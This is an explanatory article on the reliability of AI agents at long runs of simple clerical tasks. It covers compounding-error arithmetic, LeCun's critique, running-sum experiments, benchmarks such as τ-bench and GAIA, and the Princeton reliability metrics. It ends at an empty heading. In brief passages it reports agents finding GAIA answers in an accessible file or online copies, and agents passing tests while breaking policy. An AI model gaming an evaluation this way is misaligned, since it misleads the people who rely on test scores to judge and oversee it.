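# Whether AI systems can reliably complete large volumes of simple long tasks

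## What does reliability mean when the work is simple but there is a lot of it?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do many clerical tasks well one at a time. If you give one of them an invoice and ask for the amount due, the answer will usually be right. But a company that wants to hand over a month of invoices needs to know how many mistakes to expect among thousands of these easy operations, and how far each mistake will spread before somebody finds it.

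*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) surveys how safety-critical branches of engineering use the word "reliability" and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It treats all four as independent of capability, meaning how hard a problem the system can solve. In invoice processing, a consistent system books the same invoice the same way twice, a robust one can handle a crooked scan, and a predictable one flags the invoices it is likely to get wrong. Safety concerns how much damage a mistake does, which is greater when the system sends money to a stranger's bank account than when it books an invoice to the wrong cost centre.

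### A thousand invoices

Entering and reconciling 1,000 supplier invoices involves nothing hard for a trained accounts payable clerk. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists the duties as posting each transaction in the software, assigning it to an account, checking the figures, and reconciling or reporting any differences. For each invoice, the clerk reads the supplier, date and amount, and picks an account code. Afterwards, the clerk compares the entries with the bank statement and investigates any mismatches.

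Entering the invoices is a *batch*, a set of separate items that each need the same simple treatment. A wrong amount on invoice 412 doesn't affect invoice 413. Keeping a running balance is a *chain*, in which each step starts from the result of the one before. If the clerk adds invoice 412 wrongly, every later balance is wrong too, even if the later additions are correct. A clerk's *working day* mixes batches and chains with other duties, such as answering a supplier's call about a late payment, writing a report the manager wants by noon, and dealing with forty invoices that arrive in the post. Somebody has to decide what to do next and remember where the interrupted job stood.

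Whether the work is a chain or a batch depends partly on how an office organises it. A clerk who carries the balance forward by hand is working a chain. If the same amounts go into a spreadsheet that recomputes the sum, the work becomes a batch with a total at the bottom, and correcting invoice 412 also corrects the total. *FinBalance* (2026), an accounting benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), is also a batch with a total. The model turns a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts into journal entries, each citing its documents, and the entries feed a balance sheet that has to balance. Where two documents contradict each other, the model has to report and classify the contradiction instead of choosing one version without saying so.

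### The model, the harness and the plan

A language model by itself cannot do the clerk's job. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model takes in text, outputs text and stops, with no memory between calls. The *harness* is the software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out the actions specified in the model's output (open this file, write this row) and determines when to stop. The model and harness together make an *agent*. Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from, but in the broad sense the harness includes these and everything else except the model.

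The *context* is the text available to the model at a given moment: instructions, documents, the results of its actions and its own earlier output. By invoice 600, the context may hold 599 earlier entries, including any wrong ones. A harness can also give the model one invoice at a time, each with a clean context. The same model may well have different error rates under these two arrangements, so an error rate describes the model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point about tests of agents, which measure how the harness and the model work together. Anthropic also distinguishes what an agent writes from the outcome of its work. A flight-booking agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the clerk's job, the outcome is the entries in the ledger.

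*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) distinguishes *planning*, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, from *execution*, which is carrying them out. In its example, an agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. Execution is a long series of small operations, each of which fetches one piece of information and combines it with what the agent has gathered so far. Planning and execution both also require knowing how to do each kind of step.

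The plan for processing invoices is already in the office manual, so nearly all the risk lies in execution. Sinha and colleagues think researchers have neglected execution because it looks trivial. A language model, unlike an ordinary program, is not guaranteed to do the thousandth step as it did the first. Nor can we assume it will be like people, who are quite reliable at a routine they have learned and tend to improve with practice. The paper also argues that some well-known failures on long puzzles, which other researchers had attributed to an inability to reason, were failures of execution in which the models followed the correct plan for many steps and then made a mistake.

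### The arithmetic of a chain

Let p be the per-step accuracy, the probability that a system gets any one step right. Assume that the steps are independent and that nothing corrects a mistake. The system then gets two steps right with probability p × p, and all n steps right with probability p^n.

If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a chain of 1,000 steps without error about 0.004% of the time, or once in some 23,000 attempts. At 99.9% per step the figure is 37%, and at 99.99% it is 90%. A system that looks nearly perfect on single invoices can therefore be useless for keeping a running balance by hand, and an improvement too small to see in a short demonstration can make it usable.

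The formula also gives the length of chain that a system can manage at a chosen rate of success. Call that rate s and the length H. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 50%, this comes to about 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, the 50% length is roughly 0.69/e, so reducing the error rate to a tenth allows a chain about ten times as long.

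A 50% chance of getting the whole chain right is a low standard for bookkeeping. If the office wants the chain to come out right nine times in ten, a system with 99% accuracy per step can handle only 10 steps, down from 69. To have a 99% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without a mistake, a system needs a per-step accuracy of about 99.999%, or one mistake in 100,000 steps.

Measured reliability depends on what counts as a step. If entering an invoice means filling in five fields, and the system gets each field right 99% of the time, only about 95% of the invoices will be entirely correct. To get 99% of invoices entirely correct, it would need 99.8% accuracy on each field. Two vendors who both advertise "99% accuracy" may therefore mean different things.

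### The same accuracy in a batch

If the 1,000 invoices are separate items, an accuracy of 99% per invoice means about ten wrong invoices and 990 usable ones. The number of wrong invoices will vary by batch, mostly between four and sixteen if the mistakes are independent, but it will average ten even if they are not. One supplier's odd layout might produce thirty mistakes in one month and none in the next two. In a chain, by contrast, whether the mistakes are independent greatly affects the result.

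| Accuracy per step or item | Chance that 1,000 chained steps all succeed | Chain length at 50% success | Chain length at 90% success | Average wrong items in a batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 | 10 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 37% | 693 | 105 | 1 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 | about 1,050 | 0.1 |

The 990 good invoices are fully usable only if somebody can tell them from the other ten. If nothing marks the bad ones, the office must either check all 1,000 or accept ten mistakes in its books without knowing where they are. The total is correct only if every amount is correct, barring errors that cancel out. If the mistakes are in the amounts, the chance that the total is right is again 0.004%, so it will almost certainly not match the bank's figure even though 99% of the invoices are correct.

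A working day can mix separate tasks with dependent ones. In an invented example, a day might include 40 invoices at 99.9% accuracy, ten supplier queries at 98%, and a reconciliation of 200 dependent lines at 99.9% per line. The chance of completing the day without a mistake is 96% × 82% × 82%, or about 64%. The chance of completing five such days without a mistake is 11%. Most of the bad days would contain a single mistake, and whether it matters depends on where it occurs. A clumsy reply to a supplier affects only that query, while an early mistake in the reconciliation affects the lines that follow. The calculation also leaves out any mistakes in deciding what to do next, which a mixed day requires and a plain batch does not.

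### What correction changes

Offices have long checked clerks' work for mistakes. Suppose a check finds and repairs a share r of the mistakes before any later step uses them. The error rate then falls from e to e(1 − r). At a raw accuracy of 99%, a check that catches nine mistakes in ten lowers the error rate to 0.1%, and the chance of completing the 1,000-step chain without an uncorrected mistake rises from almost zero to 37%. A check that catches 99 in 100 raises that chance to 90%. The manageable length of a chain grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r), so adding a good check to a mediocre worker's output can improve reliability on a long chain as much as using a much better worker.

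The substitution overstates the benefit of a check in two ways. First, it ignores the harm a check can do. If the checker also changes one right entry in a thousand into a wrong one, the effective error rate in the first example is about 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and the 1,000-step chain succeeds 14% of the time instead of 37%. Second, it treats r as one fixed share of all mistakes, when most checks catch some kinds of mistake well and miss others. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction twice so that debits equal credits, exposes an amount mistyped on one side but not an invoice booked to the wrong account, because the debits and credits still balance.

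The timing of checks also matters. If the clerk compares the running balance with the bank's every fifty lines, a slip means redoing at most fifty lines. Waiting until the end of the month to compare them would reveal only that there is an error somewhere in a thousand lines.

### Must errors compound?

The formula became famous in AI through an argument by Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, that language models have no future. Language models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce each token (a word or part of a word) based on the tokens before it. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at MIT, LeCun (2023) pictured all possible token sequences as a large tree with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If any one token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks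 exponentially as n grows. LeCun wrote on his slide that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The redesign he had in mind was a system that plans its answer, by searching for one that satisfies explicit objectives, before putting it into words.

LeCun (2024) showed the slide again at Harvard with the formula unchanged, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the same declaration in September 2025.

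LeCun counts errors per token, which is a much smaller unit than a step. If one ledger entry takes 50 tokens and each has a 1% chance of going fatally wrong, only about 60% of single entries will be right. A system that gets 99% of entries right must have a fatal error rate of about 0.02% per token. LeCun's argument still holds, since with any e above zero the chance of avoiding a fatal error approaches zero as the output grows, but it may take a very long output to get there.

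Sinha and colleagues accept the same formula, but instead of fixing the error rate and letting the task grow, as LeCun does, they fix the success rate for the whole task and ask how the manageable length changes as per-step accuracy improves. Going from 80% to 81% per step raises the 50% length from 3.1 steps to 3.3, while going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 34 to 69. Near perfection, the gain in length for a given small gain in accuracy is about 0.69/(1 − p)², so it is inversely proportional to the square of the error rate. The length doubles each time across a series of models scoring 98%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% on single steps, even though the shrinking gains in accuracy make progress appear to be slowing, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title. If a worker's economic value lies in the length of task they can finish, as the practice of paying people by the hour suggests, tests made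 of short questions understate the value of the last fractions of a percent.

The two readings are mathematically compatible. LeCun is right about sufficiently long outputs at any fixed error rate, and Sinha and colleagues are right that a low enough error rate will suffice for any fixed length. They disagree over whether developers can keep halving the error rate without the redesign. The formula doesn't show whether that is possible or what resources each halving would take. An accounts office can ignore the infinite limit because its chains of steps end. To complete a thousand steps without error at 99% confidence, an error rate of one in 100,000 steps is low enough.

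Both arguments also need three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) sets out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. In a March 2024 interview, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Sinha and colleagues adopt the assumptions only for their derivation and say that real models break them.

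Take the constant rate first. In their running-sum experiments Sinha and colleagues found that per-step accuracy itself fell as the task went on, which makes long chains worse than p^n would suggest. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the formula errs in the opposite direction. By their reading of earlier measurements, only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and carry serious risk; the rest follow from grammar and from what is already on the page. They therefore use two error rates, with k risky tokens among n:

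P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

If k, the number of risky tokens, grows more slowly than n, and the error rate of the ordinary tokens falls towards zero as context builds up, the chance of success falls far more slowly than on LeCun's curve. If k stops growing, success no longer depends on length. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the three quantities together on one benchmark, so these curves are plausible shapes and have not been fitted to data. The assumption that k levels off may suit an essay, which settles its main claims early, but it does not suit a pile of invoices, where each one brings a new amount and a new account code. The number of risky tokens then grows in proportion to the pile, and success again decays exponentially, with k in place of n. For routine clerical work, counting steps is therefore better than counting tokens, and p^n, with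 n as the number of steps, remains a sensible first estimate.

Whether errors are independent can have a surprisingly large effect on reliability. A system could average 99% accuracy per step by completing half of its jobs perfectly and running at 98% on the other half, which have badly scanned documents. It would complete about half of its 1,000-step jobs without an error, compared with 0.004% if errors were independent at the same average rate. Estimating the chance of a flawless run therefore requires knowing how errors cluster as well as the average accuracy.

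The assumption of no recovery drew the earliest objection. In the 2023 forum thread *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, the writer Gwern pointed out that a model working through a problem in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice it and revise it. The probability of error then rises and falls, which the formula does not allow. Another participant replied that this does not address a second concern, which is that as a model's output gets longer, it drifts further from any text in its training data, and that data gives less guidance on how to get back. The same participant accepted that some abilities, such as grammar, might never decay with length. The internet is full of small grammatical slips followed by correct text, so a model can learn to continue correctly after one.

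Miranda makes the dispute testable by replacing permanent errors with a process in which a system is either on track or off track, and has some chance at each step of getting back on track. If the system goes off track with probability e and recovers with probability c, its chance of being on track after many steps settles at c/(c + e) instead of falling to zero. With e at 1% and c at 10%, that is about 91%, whether after 1,000 steps or 100,000. One way to provide recovery is a hard checker, which accepts or rejects each step by a fixed rule and lets the model try again. Miranda proposes fitting both curves, the one that falls to zero and the one that levels off, to real systems' success rates at different task lengths to see which fits better. For the clerk, being on track would mean that today's balance is right, even if earlier errors had to be corrected. But a correct balance doesn't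 undo a payment that has already gone to the wrong account.

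## How is success measured?

An agent's score for the same work can vary widely depending on how much of a task has to be right, how many attempts the tester counts and who marks the result. An office has to know all three before it can use a vendor's "90% success" figure in calculations about chains or batches.

### Partial credit and whole-task success

Suppose each task in a test is to post 20 invoices, and an agent always posts 19 of them correctly. It scores 95% if the test gives partial credit, but zero if a task counts only when all 20 are correct.

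*T1-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that hold conversations and use software tools, reports both partial and strict scores. The partial scores compare the agent's tool calls (requests to a program, such as "look up this booking") with a reference list. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the agent called. The strict score is 1 only if the agent made every required call with every required detail and obtained exactly the reference outputs. An unnecessary extra call lowers precision but does not by itself cause the agent to fail the conversation.

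Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and partial credit shows developers that difference. It also suits a batch of separate items, where 19 correct invoices are useful even if another is wrong. It works poorly for a chain, such as a running balance, where each step depends on the one before. If the marker checks each addition separately, an agent that makes one error in 1,000 lines scores 99.9% but hands over a wrong final balance. If the marker compares every balance with the true one, an error on line 3 makes every later balance wrong, so the agent loses nearly all the marks despite doing 999 additions correctly.

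### One attempt, every attempt or the best attempt

Language models can produce different results from the same input, so careful testers run each task several times. They can then report the average success rate, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (*pass@k*), or the chance that all k succeed (*pass^k*).

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where a company wants the same request handled properly every time. If a tester runs a task n times and c runs succeed, the estimates are

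pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs there are ten possible pairs, and six of them contain only successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average.

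An average success rate of 90% is compatible with very different values of pass^8:

| How the failures fall | Average of single attempts | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt at each task has a 90% chance | 90% | 43% | almost 100% |
| The same tenth of tasks always fails | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9^8. Any other pattern of failures with the same average gives a pass^8 between these two extremes.

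A higher pass^8 doesn't mean that more of the work is right. An office normally processes each invoice once, and if it picks eight different invoices at random from a large pile, the chance that the agent gets all eight right is 43% in both rows. In the first row, a second attempt at a failed invoice would succeed nine times out of ten, so comparing the two attempts would expose most mistakes. In the second row, the second attempt would fail too, but the office can learn which kinds of invoice the agent gets wrong and give those to a clerk.

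The most favourable measure is pass@k, which counts a task as a success if any of k attempts succeeds. Researchers adopted it for writing computer code, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. But knowing that one of eight different versions of a ledger entry is right doesn't help someone who can't tell which one it is.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency separately by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate of single attempts. The same ratio with pass^8 would be 0.48 for the first row and 1 for the second. An agent that always passes the same one task in ten and always fails the rest would also get 1, so the ratio is useful only alongside the average.

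### What τ-bench tests

τ-bench puts an agent in the place of a customer-service employee at an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). The agent has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written company policy. A second language model plays the customer and reveals what it wants in the course of a conversation.

In 2024 the best agent tested, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and 35% at the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. It would have been about 2% if the agent had a 61% chance of success on every shop task, and 61% if it always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest. So the agent could do some shop tasks nearly every time, but there were many it did on one attempt and failed on another.

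Yao and colleagues also read 36 of the agent's failures. In just over half, the agent gave the customer wrong information, left information out, or got a detail of a tool call wrong. In a quarter, it broke or misunderstood a rule. In the remaining fifth, which are closest to bulk work, it completed only part of a request with several parts. For example, one customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. Tasks that required more changes to the database had lower success rates.

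Scores have since risen a great deal. *τ-voice*, from Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, reports a best single-attempt score of about 85% for text models, naming Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. An 85% average is consistent with a pass^8 anywhere from 27% to 85%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* lists a best score of 51.3% on a harder successor, in which the agent has to find the rules in a bank's internal documents.

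### Programs, experts and models as graders

τ-bench uses a fixed program to score agents. To pass, an agent must leave the database as a correct agent would have left it, and its messages must include any figures the customer needed. This scoring is quick and repeatable, and it lets the agent word its messages freely. But it misses anything that affects neither the database nor the required figures. For example, Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass even if it breaks the policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

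Grading programs also reject good work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. The grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes to the test and a switch to a less restrictive harness. In a later version of τ-bench, the same model was marked as failing a flight-booking task because it found a policy loophole that served the customer better than the expected solution.

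Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench. An agent that did such a task correctly could be marked wrong, and would also look overconfident if it had said it was sure. Sierra has since added corrections from users of the test to its *τ³-Bench*.

Experts can judge whether a letter to a supplier or a summary of a dispute is usable, which a program can't do. Some of the evidence on task length is based on workers' ratings of whether they would accept what an AI produced. Anthropic treats expert judgement as the standard for checking other graders, but it is slow and expensive, and experts disagree. They also miss small errors in work that looks right. For example, an expert might approve a tidy ledger with two digits swapped if they don't check it against the invoice.

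A language model with a rubric (a written list of criteria) can mark large quantities of free text more cheaply than experts can. Its marks may change from one run to the next, so Anthropic advises comparing them with those of human experts, using a separate judge for each criterion, and allowing the answer "Unknown". It is harder to predict which mistakes the judge will miss. For example, it will approve an incorrect figure if it misreads the same smudged number as the agent.

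Most bulk clerical work has a right answer for each item, so the best grader is usually a program with a carefully checked answer key. Experts are more useful for checking the key and grading the parts that require judgement.

### The Princeton reliability metrics

Six Princeton researchers wrote *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* because they thought a single success rate hid too much. They turned their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench left after the audit. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers switched off the deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model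 allowed it.

A task's score for *consistency* of outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Other consistency metrics compare the actions taken, their order, and the time and money spent.

*Robustness* is accuracy under some disturbance divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. To measure it, the researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats of data, and reworded the instructions five ways without changing their meaning.

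For *predictability*, each agent rated its confidence after finishing. Calibration measures whether tasks with a stated confidence of 80% succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures. The summary figure is based on the Brier score, which squares the gap between confidence and result, so a failure scores 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.09 at 30%.

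*Safety* is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a rule violation and the average severity of those violations. GPT-4o identified the violations and rated their severity from the record of each run. The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the first three dimensions. It excludes safety because an average would hide a rare but severe violation.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but several did worse when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA. The newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was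 a wrong charge or refund, which matters for an accounts office.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers the same 15 models. The newest are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the finding may not hold for models released after mid-2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

The tracker also describes two corrections. Some agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in an accessible file or in copies online, and the researchers blocked both routes. They also replaced their first formula for outcome consistency, which Princeton's *Methodology* page still shows. It gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all agree, so a four-to-one split, which now scores 0.36, counted the same as a three-to-two split. The final figures are therefore not comparable with earlier ones, including the range of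 30% to 75% for outcome consistency that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper* when they announced the preprint.

### How far to trust the reliability scores

The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on their scales. On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy runs from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability runs only from 0.69 to 0.87. But even weak agents score fairly high on reliability. An agent that always fails has perfect outcome consistency, and one that always states 50% confidence gets 0.75 for predictability regardless of its results. The least accurate agent on the leaderboard scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the best agent's 0.87. From the lowest score to the highest, the failure rate falls by about three quarters, and the gap between overall reliability and a perfect score shrinks by a little more than half. By this measure, reliability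 still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than the raw ranges suggest.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, raised other problems. Equal weights don't match any particular office's priorities. A bank, for example, cares much more about a wrong payment than about uneven computing costs. Self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question. Nobody had established how well the judge model rates harm, and if some of the twelve metrics rise and fall together, the overall score counts the same property twice. The researchers add that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and that another harness could give a different profile.

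A more basic objection is that reliability is just accuracy, because an agent that is always right is also consistent and can safely be certain. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy but not below it. Two agents can be equally accurate even if one fails on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, and the other fails on a different set each day. In their announcement, the researchers said that unpredictable failures would stop mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and doubted that language-model agents were on course to get there. They also conceded that reliability was not necessarily improving slowly just because it was improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would have reached perfect reliability in three years, though they expected each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard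 as the last.

For bulk clerical work, the main limitation of these scores is that none of them gives the chance of finishing the job. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* sets this definition aside for agents in general, because nobody can list all the requests they will meet or agree on what counts as a failure. But an accounts office knows roughly what its invoices look like and what a wrong entry is, so it can estimate the chance of processing 1,000 invoices without a mistake if it tests enough of them.

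### How many error-free trials are enough?

Suppose an agent completes n tasks without a mistake. If its true failure rate is f and the tasks are independent draws from the work it will do, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − f)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

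| Error-free trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong items per 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11% | 109 |
| 52 | 5.6% | 56 |
| 165 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The first and third rows are the sizes of Princeton's τ-bench and GAIA sets. An agent with a perfect score on either could still make far too many mistakes to keep a ledger. An agent that completes 52 tasks without a mistake could still have a failure rate of nearly 6%. If each task were one step of a chain, an agent with that failure rate would have only an even chance of completing 12 steps. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks without a mistake. One mistake in the 3,000 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.16%.

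Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. That is enough to notice a large improvement while building an agent, but even if the agent passes every task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14% with 20 tasks and 6% with 50.

Repeating the same tasks is a poor substitute for testing more tasks. If the agent always fails on credit notes and none of the 26 tasks contains one, no number of repeats will reveal the problem. Five runs of the 26 tasks without a failure therefore don't justify the 2.3% upper bound on the failure rate that 130 different tasks would give. The sample has to come from the office's own work, including its bad scans and unusual suppliers.

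The grader also has to be more accurate than the agent. If the agent gets one entry in 1,000 wrong and the grader wrongly rejects one correct entry in 100, about ten of every eleven reported failures will be grading errors. An office that wants to test for a 0.1% error rate could run the agent on 3,000 old invoices its clerks have already posted and reconciled, and have somebody check every entry where the agent and the clerks disagree, since some of the mistakes will be the clerks'.

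## How many dependent steps can a model carry out before it slips?

Researchers study long chains of dependent steps with artificial tasks, because offices rarely have thousands of real chains in which somebody has checked every step. In these tasks, each step is easy, a program computes the right answer at every point, and researchers can make the chain as long as they like.

### Keeping a running sum

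Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it receives one or more of these words and must look up their values, add them to the running total, and reply with only the new total.

Suppose the dictionary lists "alarm" as 88, "coach" as −31, "doubt" as −64 and "cable" as −32. The model has to look up each word in a message and add its value to a running total. If the first message is "alarm, coach", the correct reply is 57. If the second is "doubt, cable", the model has to start from 57, subtract 64 and 32, and reply −39.

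In the main experiment, each turn contained a single word. The researchers tested seven models from 2025 that anyone can download: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning, and ran each one 100 times. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% whole-task success within 15 turns, which means its accuracy per step averaged about 95.5% at most over those turns. At a constant 99% per step, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

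Larger models in both families completed more steps before slipping. This is a little surprising, because the task requires no extra knowledge and most of the smaller models could already do a single step. The models were also nearly perfect at each half of the step alone, whether looking up values or adding two numbers. When the researchers supplied each number and the model only had to add it to its previous total, accuracy declined slowly. It declined fastest when the model also had to look up the number. The hard part seems to be keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

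A minority of the failures were formatting errors. For example, Qwen3-8B often wrote out the whole addition instead of just the answer, and the researchers counted this as a mistake.

### Planted mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. One possible cause is the growing context, since models often perform worse with more text. Another is *self-conditioning*, in which a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones. An ordinary run can't separate the two, because by turn 100 the context is longer and also contains more mistakes.

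To separate the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier reply is right, any decline since turn 1 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 then falls as the share of wrong replies rises, length can't explain that drop, because the context is equally long in each case. They counted a turn as correct if the total changed by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

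Both causes were real. With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, but models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect. However, even these large models became less accurate as the number of wrong replies in the history increased. Using a bigger model therefore largely solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not self-conditioning.

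The researchers' explanation is that language models learn mainly by predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. The same tendency helps a model pick up a task from a few correct examples. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines a related failure, in which agents built on small models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It connects this with an older finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to repeat it.

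Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of likely text. Second, the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers read didn't refer back to earlier answers, and the models may have been adding up the words again from the start.

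Gemma 3 models, which are not reasoning models, still made more mistakes after a history of planted ones when asked to think step by step, although the planted history contained flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results. The Gemma models improved at first, but rechecking filled their context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. This is easy to do in a running sum, because the last total contains everything the next step needs, but harder in a job where line 900 may depend on a note at line 12.

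To see whether self-conditioning matters outside controlled experiments, the researchers read other people's annotations of failed agent runs. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a test of household tasks resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted mistakes, because an agent that searches a shop for the wrong product ten times may be copying its own errors or may not know what else to try.

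### Long sums in a single reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models the whole list of words at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six words. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, managed over 100. The table gives the 2025 results for four commercial reasoning models, with two columns calculated from them by assuming that every step has the same independent chance of error.

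| Model (tested in 2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied mistakes | Implied steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 5 |

The researchers ran commercial models only 20 to 50 times each, too few to rank Claude 4 Sonnet above Grok 4, but GPT-5's lead is too large to be due to chance. Its implied error rate of about 0.01% is far below that of the small models in the turn-by-turn test. Even so, an office that wanted the sum right 99 times in 100 might have been able to trust it with only about a hundred entries.

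When a model sees a whole list of numbers at once, it can add them in any order, split them into groups and go over them again, so the steps don't strictly depend on one another. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a series of small matrices to multiply, which is harder to do in parallel. Models without reasoning could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again substantially increased the length of the series that models could handle.

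How the work is divided into turns also affects performance, but the effect differs between models. For the same total number of steps, Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns than with fewer turns of more steps each, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either the fewest or the most steps per turn. Someone deciding whether to give a model one invoice at a time or fifty will therefore have to test both.

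### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

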